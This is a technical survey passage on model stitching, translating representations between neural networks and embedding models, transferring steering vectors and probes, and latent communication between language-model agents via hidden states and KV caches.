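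Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for the second explanation. For each layer of B, they trained a detector to tell B's normal states from foreign ones. After task training, the detectors could in most cases completely separate S's output from B's own states, even though the joined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. The clearest evidence came from joining a network to itself at a single layer. S started as the identity, which is already a perfect solution, yet at some layers training moved its output to states that the detector classified as foreign. Where state matching gave high accuracy, by contrast, S's output looked like B's normal states.

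The same experiments show that task training is a poor way to measure similarity. Any sensible measure should rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself. CKA and state matching always did, while task-trained stitching did for 64% of the layers in ResNets and 24% in vision transformers. Across separately trained ResNets, task-trained stitching identified the corresponding layer 35% of the time, compared with 66% for the accuracy of state-matched networks and 96% for CKA.

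### Why the wrong state can give the right answer

The two-neuron networks from the first section show how this happens. B's output weights are 5 and 2, and the correct output for A's state (a, b) is 2a + 5b. S can produce this output by swapping the two numbers. But it can also do so by turning (a, b) into (0.4a + b, 0), because 5 × (0.4a + b) equals 2a + 5b. For the state (3, 1), this second S would produce (2.2, 0), although B's own state would have been (1, 3). Both versions of S make the joined network correct for every input, so training on the task does not favor the swap. The difference would appear only if B had a second output that used the other neuron.

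A trained layer can join two classifiers even if they represent pictures differently. Suppose A's states form ten tight clusters, one for each class, with linearly independent centres c₁ to c₁₀. Then for any ten target states t₁ to t₁₀, there is a matrix S with S cᵢ = tᵢ for every i. Each tᵢ can be any state that B assigns to class i. S works like a lookup table with ten entries, passing B the class but nothing else that A computed about the picture.

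Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that such a table is enough by joining networks to clustered random noise. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise to it to produce many artificial states, and trained S to feed these into a real network. For a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the next one and 100% after that. The original network is about 76% accurate on real photographs. In a simpler version of the experiment, accuracy fell when they made the clusters less distinct, as the lookup explanation predicts.

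In one experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a sender that had learned to name the colour of plain squares to a network that recognised handwritten digits in greyscale images with 99% accuracy. After training on coloured squares, with each colour standing for a digit, the joined network was 100% accurate at every cut, although none of the images contained a digit. In another test, they joined a network to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that the correct answer for a 7 was 8. The trained layer S learned this too, especially at later layers, although a faithful translation of the network's states would have given the wrong answers.

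They also fed photographs through an ImageNet network into a network trained on birdsong. At the last cut, the joined network sorted ten classes of photographs with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. This result is less remarkable because only the birdsong network's final classifier remained at that cut. At the earliest cuts, accuracy was 15% to 25%.

The networks in the 2021 experiments may still have had much in common. Separately trained networks that learn from the same photographs probably compute many of the same things, and the layers where state matching worked support that. But the high accuracy of a task-trained joined network is poor evidence for it. Improved accuracy is also poor evidence that the sender's representation is better, since Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which each improved the other, and a network that improved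 when joined to itself.

A failed join is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity think task training can still show that two networks are incompatible, because it is such a permissive test. Smith and colleagues object that training may not have found a good S. Csiszárik and colleagues had found that S sometimes got stuck when training started from random values, while starting from the least-squares solution worked consistently well. A failed join is therefore evidence of incompatibility only after a serious attempt to train S.

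Lookup is a practical problem for two systems meant to exchange internal states. If the trained layer S passes on only the sender's answer, a word of text would have conveyed the same information. An adapter that transfers caches between language models can fail in a similar way.

### Controls

Bansal and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues used an untrained sender as a control, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes this to quantify unwanted learning. The control is necessary but too weak. It shows that S cannot solve the task from arbitrary states, but it cannot detect whether S is just relabeling a trained sender's class clusters, because an untrained network does not sort its deeper states neatly by class. The table lists further checks.

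| Change to the experiment | Result that should cause suspicion |
|---|---|
| Replace A with an untrained network | Accuracy stays high |
| Put the same S into B alone and train it in the same way | B improves as much as the joined network does |
| Join layers at very different depths | They do as well as corresponding layers |
| Shift or shuffle the labels before training S | S learns the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones |
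| Compare S's output with B's own states | A detector can tell them apart |
| Train S on inputs that A cannot distinguish from real ones | Agreement with B collapses on real inputs |

Putting S into B alone matters most when the joined network beats both originals, as it did in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Mai, Zhang and colleagues joined two large 24-layer image encoders to classify satellite images. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, and SigLIP2 from images and text. S was a small two-layer network, which made it more flexible than an affine map.

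Task training alone failed at early cuts. After layer 2, the network with DINOv2 as A and SigLIP2 as B reached 25%, while a linear classifier on either original reached 47% or 54%. Matching states at the cut left only small errors, but B's frozen layers could amplify them. Mai and colleagues therefore first trained S so that the joined network reproduced B's final states, and then trained it on the task. This gave 52% at layer 2 and 72% at layer 18. At every cut tested, the joined networks also beat each original with the same S inserted into it, so the gain did not come from the extra layer alone, and the two encoders apparently contributed different information.

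This has a practical use even if S does not translate faithfully. Systems that combine a language model with two image encoders normally run both encoders in full. When Mai and colleagues let the encoders share their first 14 layers, the system kept 84% of the second encoder's benefit while using 40% of the extra computing resources that encoder would normally need.

The last check in the table is the most demanding. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from an image of random noise and adjust it until A's state at the cut is almost the same as for a real photograph. B may still respond differently to the two images. They train S on many such artificial images to reproduce B's responses to them, then test the joined network on real photographs. If B responds to each artificial image much as it does to the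 original photograph, S learns roughly what it would have learned from the photographs. If B relies on features that barely affect A's state, its responses to the two images differ and S learns the wrong map.

One of their senders learned from pictures in which coloured pixels revealed the class, while the receiver learned from ordinary pictures. Standard stitching gave high agreement between the two in the deep layers, even with state matching. With the artificial images, agreement soon fell to chance. The control does not work when S trains on the correct labels, because that training does not use B's responses.

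Athanasiadis and colleagues also showed that S can pick up clues that neither network learned to use. They added class-specific pixels to the images only after training both networks, and the joined network learned to depend on them. Scrambling such clues in the test images reveals this dependence. State matching alone did not prevent it, so state matching is safer than task training but does not guarantee that S will ignore such clues.

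The artificial-image test may be too strict if the goal is only to pass states between two models. A and B could ignore different features of strange images and still exchange useful states about ordinary ones. The test is right for checking whether two networks rely on the same information, but all its results so far come from image classifiers.

### Joined language models

A lookup table with ten entries is not enough for a language model, which has to assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens in varied contexts. Stitching is therefore more informative for language models, particularly when S is never trained on the prediction task. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. They fixed the layer in the smaller model and used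 SVCCA to choose the layer in the larger one. They then trained an affine map in each direction by state matching, with an added penalty if applying both maps in turn did not restore the original state.

The table gives the loss on web text (lower is better), which is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the correct next token.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Small into large | Large into small |
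|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2b and 9b | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six joined models still predict text, so B's late layers can use A's states after an affine conversion. But none does better than either of its original models. The best, GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, performs almost as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the worst relative case, Gemma-2 2b feeding 9b, the loss is 0.92 higher than for 9b alone. Assuming natural logarithms, the correct token typically gets about 40% of the probability that 9b alone gives it.

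When the smaller model is the sender, its states may contain less than the larger model needs. That cannot easily explain why the larger model's states made the smaller model's predictions 8% to 17% worse than its own states did. Chen and colleagues also converted states into the other model's space and back, then let the original model finish the computation. This raised the loss by less than 1% for the smaller models and by 1.4% to 13% for the larger ones. Most of the information therefore survives the conversion, and much of the degradation arises when the other model's layers process it.

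Chen and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, since they stayed within families whose models were trained on the same data. But their test was harder than Cheng and colleagues' transplant of a state for "France" between models, because that receiver had processed the rest of the sentence itself. In a stitched model, every state that reaches B's late layers comes from A, so errors in all of them can add up. Passing a few states into a receiver that has also processed the text may work where replacing its early layers does not.

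## Finding a translation between two representation spaces

A layer trained on a task can connect two networks without translating faithfully between them. It is therefore safer to fit a map on the networks' internal states alone, as state matching does, and then test it on inputs that were not used to fit it.

The right method depends on how many pairs are available. A pair consists of the states that networks A and B compute for the same input. Anyone who can run both networks can make as many pairs as they like, while someone who has only stored vectors from an unknown network may have none.

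### Many pairs

Pairing hidden states from two language models takes some care because their tokenizers split text differently. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) cut each text only where all the models they train on have a token boundary. They record each model's hidden state at the last token before the cut, so both states in a pair come from exactly the same text.

Suppose X and Y are the centred tables of A's and B's states. The simplest translation is the least-squares map from state matching, the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, so XᵀXW = XᵀY, and therefore

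W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

To translate a new state, one subtracts A's average state, multiplies by W and adds B's average state.

Between two models of width 4,096, the matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. If there are no more training pairs than dimensions, W can usually fit the pairs exactly even when the two networks are unrelated, as CCA can, so only the error on new inputs is informative. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to XᵀX, which keeps the entries of W small.

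A more drastic remedy is to allow only rotations and reflections, which are the matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. Finding the best one is the Procrustes problem, and it also has an exact solution:

1. For any such Q, ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes this trace as large as possible.
2. A singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
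3. The trace then equals tr(ΣZ), with Z = VᵀQᵀU. Since Z is orthogonal too, none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity.
4. This gives Q = UVᵀ.

A rotation cannot undo stretching. When the first neuron of the two-neuron network A was scaled up tenfold, the network's state (3, 1) became (30, 1). Least squares would find this change exactly, but a rotation preserves the length of (3, 1), about 3.2, so it cannot produce (30, 1), whose length is about 30. But if two networks differ by a rotation plus noise, restricting the map to rotations stops it from fitting much of the noise.

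### One rotation for images and text

The restriction can matter a great deal when a map has to work on something new. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) studies models with one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. It compares two versions of one such model, CLIP, trained on different data. It also compares a larger CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA, which have different designs.

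The researchers fitted a single rotation for each comparison, using only images. On photographs of cats and dogs, it raised the average cosine similarity between a translated image embedding and the target model's own embedding from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The same rotation also aligned the two models' text embeddings. This was far from guaranteed, because images and texts occupy separate regions within each model, so maps can agree on the images and still differ on the texts. An unrestricted linear map and a small nonlinear network both brought images closer to their targets than the rotation did, but they did worse on text and at matching translated images to translated class names.

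A theorem in the same paper suggests why. These models compare images with texts only through inner products. If two models have the same width and give the same inner products on a varied enough set of examples, some matrix A converts one model's image embeddings into the other's. The text embeddings must then change by the inverse transpose of A to keep the inner products the same. If A doubles a direction for images, it has to halve that direction for texts. The same matrix works for both only if it neither stretches nor shrinks anything, as with a rotation. Gupta and colleagues also proved that A must be a rotation when the images are varied enough, because all embeddings in these models have length 1. If an unrestricted matrix fitted to the images picked up a little false stretching, it would therefore move the texts the wrong way.

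Images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit a rotation that worked on the remaining classes, and a rotation fitted on images of pets also worked on images of everyday objects. A company that changes its embedding model might therefore convert its stored vectors instead of recomputing billions of them. However, the tests mostly measured whether the rotation preserved the class of an image or text, and they used final embeddings from models with closely related training objectives. The hidden states of two language models may not be related so simply.

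### A few shared anchors

When only a few pairs are available, one can avoid fitting a map altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of items, called anchors, that both networks process. They then replace each state x by its cosine similarities to the anchors' states a₁ to aₖ,

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

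Suppose network A places the anchor "dog" at (1, 0), the anchor "car" at (0, 1) and a new item at (3, 4). The new item's vector has length 5, so its cosine similarities with the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the relative representation when another network has the same arrangement in different coordinates.

| Change to all states | Anchors | New item | Relative representation |
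|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (−4, 3) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Ten times larger | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (30, 40) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| First coordinate tripled | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (9, 4) | (0.91, 0.41) |
| Shifted by (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (4, 5) | (0.91, 0.98) |

The description does not change under rotation or uniform scaling, because neither changes angles. Centring both networks' states first would remove the shift, but the method does not correct for stretching along one direction.

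Moschella and colleagues tried this on two published sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 words that both sets contain. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. In relative coordinates it was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word. The ten nearest neighbours overlapped only partly, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.39 depending on the direction of comparison.

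Relative representations also allow stitching without a trained connecting layer, because a classifier trained on the relative representations from one encoder can be used on those from another. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell good ratings from bad using English product reviews, and was then tested on reviews in other languages, each with its own separately trained encoder. The anchors were English reviews and their translations. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 90 for English, 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese. With ordinary embeddings, the three other languages scored between 44 and 54, about chance level.

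Swapping image encoders was harder. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, classifiers scored 73 to 82 with the encoder they had trained on, but 31 to 62 with a different one.

The receiver in these experiments was trained on relative representations from the start, whereas a frozen language model takes ordinary hidden states as input. One can convert a relative representation back by solving for the direction of the receiver's state. Each anchor gives one linear equation, so this requires at least as many independent anchors as the receiver has dimensions. With 300 anchors and a width of 4,096, the equations leave 3,796 dimensions undetermined, so a few anchors are enough to compare items but not to rebuild a state.

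### No pairs at all

Without any pairs, the only information left is the shape of the two clouds of vectors. If the clouds have the same irregular shape, there may be just one way to lay one over the other. A regular shape would allow several ways, just as a square fits onto another square in four rotations.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that this can work for text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, gives each model an input adapter into a shared space and an output adapter back out, with a small network between them that both models use. A vector translated from model A to model B passes through A's input adapter, the shared network and B's output adapter.

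Part of the training is adversarial. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real vectors of model B, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. Further discriminators do the same in the shared space. But this only makes the overall distribution of translated vectors resemble that of B's vectors. If the translator swapped two topics, putting passages about cooking where B puts sport and vice versa, the discriminator might not detect it.

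Cycle consistency penalizes the translator if a vector translated from A to B and back ends up far from where it started. This prevents the translator from discarding information, but it does not rule out the swap of cooking and sport either, since a second swap undoes the first. A third penalty applies when translation changes the inner products between vectors. It can detect the swap because cooking and sport have different relations to other topics, such as health or farming. Finally, a vector mapped into the shared space and back to its own model must come out nearly unchanged.

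Jha and colleagues trained their translators on two separate sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions and answers from Wikipedia. Model A embedded one set and model B the other. To test a translator, they translated new vectors from A and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from B belonged to the same text, which would almost never happen by chance.

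The main test used five models. E5, GTE and Stella are built on the language model BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. Among the three BERT-based models, vec2vec found the right match at least 99% of the time, but so did using A's vectors unchanged in B's space. These models presumably still share coordinates because of their common origin, so their results provide little evidence about translation. For models with different origins, unchanged vectors practically never matched. The table leaves out the BERT-based pairs.

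| Translation | Test texts | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Between models of different origin | Natural Questions | 82–100% |
| Between models of different origin | tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Between models of different origin | medical records | 1–60% |
| From CLIP to a text model | Natural Questions | 0–72% |
| From a text model to CLIP | Natural Questions | 0–35% |

The translations were less accurate when the texts differed from those used in training, and when one of the models had also learned from images. The medical results also show that cosine similarity can be a poor measure of success. For translations from GTR to E5, the average similarity to the correct vector was 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on medical records, yet correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. Medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right record but closer to hundreds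 of wrong ones.

Training was also unreliable. In fifteen runs with different random starting weights, only three reached 80% correct matches for a pair of unrelated models, compared with fourteen for a related pair. Jha and colleagues therefore kept the best of several runs. Someone with no paired examples would need another way to recognise a good run. For the translator from GTE to GTR, removing either cycle consistency or the preservation of inner products reduced correct matches from 91% to zero.

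A later replication removed much of this difficulty. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, does without adversarial training and instead creates approximate pairs:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and match A's clusters to B's so that the similarities between clusters agree as well as possible.
2. Use the centres of the matched clusters as anchors, and compute relative representations for all vectors. Repeat both steps 30 times and combine the results.
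3. Pair each vector from A with the average of its 50 nearest vectors from B, and solve the Procrustes problem for these pairs.
4. Translate A's vectors with the result, pair them with their new nearest neighbours and fit again, many times over.

This method needed only 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec had needed one to seven days on a graphics card. It found the right match 96% to 100% of the time in all twenty directions between the same five models. From E5 to GTR, correct matches rose from 82% to 96%. For GTR and GTE, the method sometimes settled on a worse solution, with about 90% correct.

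Dar's result is stronger evidence for a shared geometry than vec2vec, because a nearly orthogonal map is much less flexible than a chain of neural networks. But the result covers only texts from Natural Questions and does not include CLIP. The failures on medical records could come from vec2vec's training or from real differences between the models.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends the idea from artificial networks to people. It uses a separate set of embeddings for each person, learned from brain scans recorded while the person looked at photographs. Rotations fitted without paired examples could translate these embeddings from one person to another.

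Translation without pairs also means that keeping an embedding model secret does little to protect a stolen database of its vectors. Existing methods can recover text from the embeddings of a known model, and vec2vec can convert vectors from an unknown model into that model's space. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the recovered text revealed at least some information about 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

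### Moving one concept between language models

An embedding model's output is meant to summarise a text, while a language model's hidden state must also support the next steps of the computation. Most attempts to translate hidden states have therefore started with something smaller, such as a steering vector or a probe (a simple classifier that detects one property from a hidden state). For example, in 2025 Narmeen Oozeer and others moved safety interventions between language models by fitting a map for each pair.

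Chen and colleagues used their affine stitching maps for the same purpose. If a map turns A's state h into hP + b, adding a steering vector v to h changes the result to (h + v)P + b. The offset b cancels when the two results are subtracted, so B's version of the steering vector is vP. Moving a probe requires a map from B's space to A's, so that the original probe can be applied to B's mapped states. Moving a sparse autoencoder requires both maps, one to bring B's state into A's space and one to carry the reconstructed state back.

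They tested steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. For each of twenty languages, they took the average difference between hidden states on text in that language and on English text. They then added this vector while Gemma-2 2b or 9b answered 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for six of the languages and the average for all twenty.

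| Language | 2b, own vector | 2b, vector from 9b | 9b, own vector | 9b, vector from 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

In the smaller model, translated vectors keep about half of their effect on average, but hardly any language is close to that average. The German vector loses almost none of its effect, and the Latvian one loses all of it. For the larger model, the averages give a figure of 70%, which is too high because the model's own vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese barely worked, while the translated ones worked. This hides the losses in languages such as Greek.

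Steering vectors transferred better for languages that are common on the web. The maps were fitted on mostly English web text, which probably contained too little Latvian for them to place it correctly. The texts used to fit a map, like those used to measure similarity, should therefore match its intended use. Vectors for particular instructions, such as a required answer format, transferred less well than vectors for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the text used to fit the maps lacked the special markers that structure a chat.

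Whole dictionaries of features lost more when moved to a larger model. The sparse autoencoders accounted for 79% to 89% of the variation in hidden states in their original models, but only 48% to 61% after the move. Some loss is unavoidable because a dictionary from a narrower model can cover only as many dimensions of the wider one as the narrower model has. The moved dictionary was still a useful starting point for training a new one, and for the Pythia pair it reduced the computation by 30% to 50%. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, moved fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to move either very well or very badly.

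Steering vectors can also transfer between model families. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated concept directions from a Gemma model into Llama. Steering with vectors translated by a Procrustes rotation scored an average of 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than steering with vectors computed in Llama. Ordinary linear regression gave worse and less consistent results, in line with the experiments on images and text.

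A translated vector can have the intended effect without closely resembling the receiver's own. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved vectors for six emotions between three models that process both images and text. Vectors moved unchanged had little effect when Ministral-3 was one of the two models. A map fitted on 3,000 general photographs without emotion labels restored the effect, even where the translated vectors were only modestly similar to the receiver's own. The map also worked for emotion vectors computed from text. It brought no such improvement between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, whose emotion vectors already corresponded.

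One can also translate a single concept without mapping the whole space. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, so each entry in its dictionary has one direction in A and another in B. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds the shared entries whose directions in A are most similar to a steering vector and averages their directions in B, giving more weight to closer matches. This method makes the translation easier to inspect but loses anything the shared dictionary lacks.

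### Probes and a common space

Probes survive translation better than steering vectors, probably because they tolerate more error. A probe works as long as the translated states fall on the correct side of a boundary, while a steering vector has to change what the receiver's later layers compute. If the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests rotates by 45 degrees, the old direction still captures about 71% of the distance between the two groups. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found this kind of robustness between base models and versions trained on another model's outputs, but those models are closely related.

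Kim and colleagues tested probes on separately trained models, using a common space instead of a separate map for each pair of models. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks. Fifteen models therefore need fifteen pairs of adapters, whereas connecting them directly would take 210 maps, one for each ordered pair. A new model can be added without changing the others, and about 10,000 matched text positions are nearly enough to fit its adapters.

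The common space was built from four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), and a fifth, OLMo, was then added. The probes detected nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Shared probes, trained on the four models' states in the common space, averaged 0.966 on those models, compared with 0.963 for separate probes trained on each model. The shared probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo, whose states were not used to train them.

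Several of the nine properties were very easy. Recognising mathematical text, for example, gave a perfect score in every case. Social bias was harder, and OLMo scored 0.853 on it, while the other models scored at least 0.956. For practical purposes, this is still close to full transfer.

However, the probe results describe only models that had already passed a compatibility test, not language models in general. For each candidate, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from its states to those of Llama and checked how often a translated state was closest to the correct one among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high-scoring group. Because the scores divide so sharply, a researcher can use this test to find out with little computation whether two models are compatible in this sense.

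### From one vector to a whole working state

Translating an embedding or a single concept leaves most of the problem of latent communication unsolved. A model with 32 layers that has read 500 tokens has computed 16,000 hidden states, along with the keys and values in its cache. These states contain information such as which word refers to which person, or which step of a calculation is finished. A steering vector only shifts hidden states along one direction, usually by the same amount whatever the text contains.

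A translation can also pass the usual tests with errors that may disrupt the receiving network's computation. It finds the right match among 8,192 embeddings if its output is closer to the correct vector than to any other. But two vectors of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by about 60% of that length. At 0.97, they differ by about a quarter of it, and as with a high CKA, the receiving network may depend on the part that differs.

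Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and used it to pass intermediate states to the larger model for questions that require several steps of reasoning. After normalisation, the translated states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own states, but they did not help it answer the questions. Adding them to its states with a small weight made no clear difference, and replacing its states with them consistently made the answers worse. Rescaling the translated states to the usual magnitude of the larger model's states did not help either.

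By contrast, when Cheng and colleagues transplanted a state for "France", the receiver's answer often changed to the right capital. Naming a capital requires a fact about one country, while a multi-step question requires the receiver to continue an unfinished line of reasoning. Zhang and Xin tested only two small models and one kind of map, so more capable models or a map trained for the purpose might do better.

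## Passing states between copies and close relatives of one model

Because copies of one language model have identical weights, one copy can load another's KV cache without an adapter and continue from it as if it had processed every token itself. This rules out translation errors like those that may have spoiled the Pythia experiment, so copies are a good case for testing what exchanging states can add to exchanging text.

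### What a copy gains from a cache

Companies that run language models routinely pass caches between copies. If many requests begin with the same long document, one machine reads it and the others load the resulting cache. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3.1-8B took 4 seconds to read 40,000 tokens on one graphics card, but 0.08 seconds to reuse a finished cache.

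Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that the receiver's output is the same whether it loads the cache or computes the keys and values itself. The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, the keys and values depend only on the inputs and the weights, so a loaded cache contains exactly what the receiver would have computed. With the same keys, values and current input, attention gives the same result, so the same state enters the next layer. This repeats up to the last layer, so the next-token probabilities are also the same.

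The proof also limits what a cache can add. In an ordinary transformer that generates text, the weights and the tokens determine every entry in the cache, so a copy that receives all the tokens can rebuild it, apart from small rounding differences between machines. For the 40,000-token input, the copy can compute the cache, which takes up about 5 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, from about 85 kilobytes of tokens. It can also recover the runner-up candidates for each word and their probabilities. Liu's survey contrasts the 15 bits or so in a token with the 40,000 in a hidden state, but this is a difference in storage. The hidden state contains no additional information for a copy that has the whole text.

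Here, "the whole text" means the sender's complete token history, including its instructions and intermediate reasoning. AI agents usually send each other only a summary of that history, which loses information. Even the whole text omits any reasoning the sender did in vectors that it never turned into tokens. A receiver with different weights also computes different states from the same text, so it may miss something that the sender worked out.

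### One hidden state against a written message

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) compares passing a hidden state with passing a short message or the full text. In one game, copy A of a Llama model reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and copy B has to name the country Alice is in. In another, A reads a tip sheet about three companies, and B has to choose one to invest in.

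B processes its question through layer 26. A's last-token hidden state, taken after the same layer, then replaces B's last-token state, and B's remaining layers continue from there. B keeps its states for the earlier tokens, so it still has the question. The table gives the share of correct answers for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| What B receives from A | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip sheets, 3B | Tip sheets, 8B |
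|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 39% | 54% |
| A written message | 69% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| One hidden state | 78% | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| A's full prompt as text | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

A single vector did better than the written message in all four cases, but the full prompt did better still. The vector's measured advantage over the message may be somewhat inflated, because Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 after trying many pairs of layers on the same two games, which had only 100 and 70 prompts. Adding or averaging the two states worked worse than replacing one with the other, perhaps because the combined state was unlike any that B normally computes.

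For ordinary benchmarks, Ramesh and Li had to use two different models, because two copies that read the same question have identical states and so have no new information to exchange. Between the 3B and 8B models, grafting a state in this way beat a text debate on five of seven benchmarks and tied on one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, grafting scored 64% and the debate 75%. One vector is probably too little to convey a solution with several steps.

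### Reasoning without choosing words

CIPHER, a method from Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, sends a vector for every step of an answer. Instead of drawing one token and taking its embedding as the next input, the model takes the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

ē = Σ pᵢ eᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ its embedding. If a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.4, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of 9 plus 0.4 times that of 6. Text would contain only one of the digits.

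CIPHER was tested in debates in which two models answer a question, receive each other's answers and revise their own. The vectors replace token embeddings in the receiver's prompt, and only the final answer is converted to text. With two copies of LLaMA-65B or LLaMA2-70B at different temperatures (a setting that controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens), CIPHER beat text debate on all five sets of questions, by 0.8 to 4.8 percentage points. For LLaMA2-70B, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.0% in arithmetic but only from 64.8% to 66.0% on GSM8K, a difference of two or three questions out of 200.

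Another experiment supports the idea that the averages help by preserving uncertainty. Using them only where the next-token prediction was uncertain worked about as well as using them everywhere, while using them only where it was confident worked much worse. CIPHER requires the models to share a vocabulary, but not embeddings. When Pham and colleagues paired LLaMA-65B with LLaMA2-70B, they applied the sender's probabilities to the receiver's embeddings.

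### Latent thoughts relayed by cache

In LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built, most agents never choose words at all. Each agent is a copy of the same model with a different role, such as planner, critic, refiner or solver. An exchange has four steps:

1. The first agent reads its instructions and the question, and computes the final hidden state for the last token.
2. A fixed matrix converts this state into the form of an input embedding. Ridge regression gives the matrix from the model's own input and output vectors, so it requires no training.
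3. The converted vector becomes the agent's next input. The agent repeats this up to 80 times, producing a series of vectors called latent thoughts.
4. The next agent places the first one's entire cache, covering both the prompt and the thoughts, in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report that when agents in a chain passed states instead of text, they were 2.8% more accurate on average, produced 71% fewer output tokens and ran four times as fast. When one agent combined the work of several specialists, accuracy was 4.6% higher than with text.

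Individual gains were often small. With Qwen3-14B in a chain, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of thirty. Accuracy fell slightly on one of the science tests. This model improved most clearly on a programming test, from 81.1% to 86.5%.

Zou and colleagues also calculate that one latent thought in the 14B model can hold as much information as 471 tokens of text. They assume that a thought combines 5,120 independent features, each positive, negative or absent. This allows 3^5120 different thoughts, about as many as there are texts of 471 tokens. The 471-token figure is an upper limit under that assumption, and a real thought may contain far less information.

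Latent thoughts contain something that the system's text lacks. But they are produced deterministically, so a copy given the same prompt could compute the same vectors itself. Passing the cache saves the next agent that computation. A separate test is needed to show whether that agent uses the thoughts or only the prompt that comes with them.

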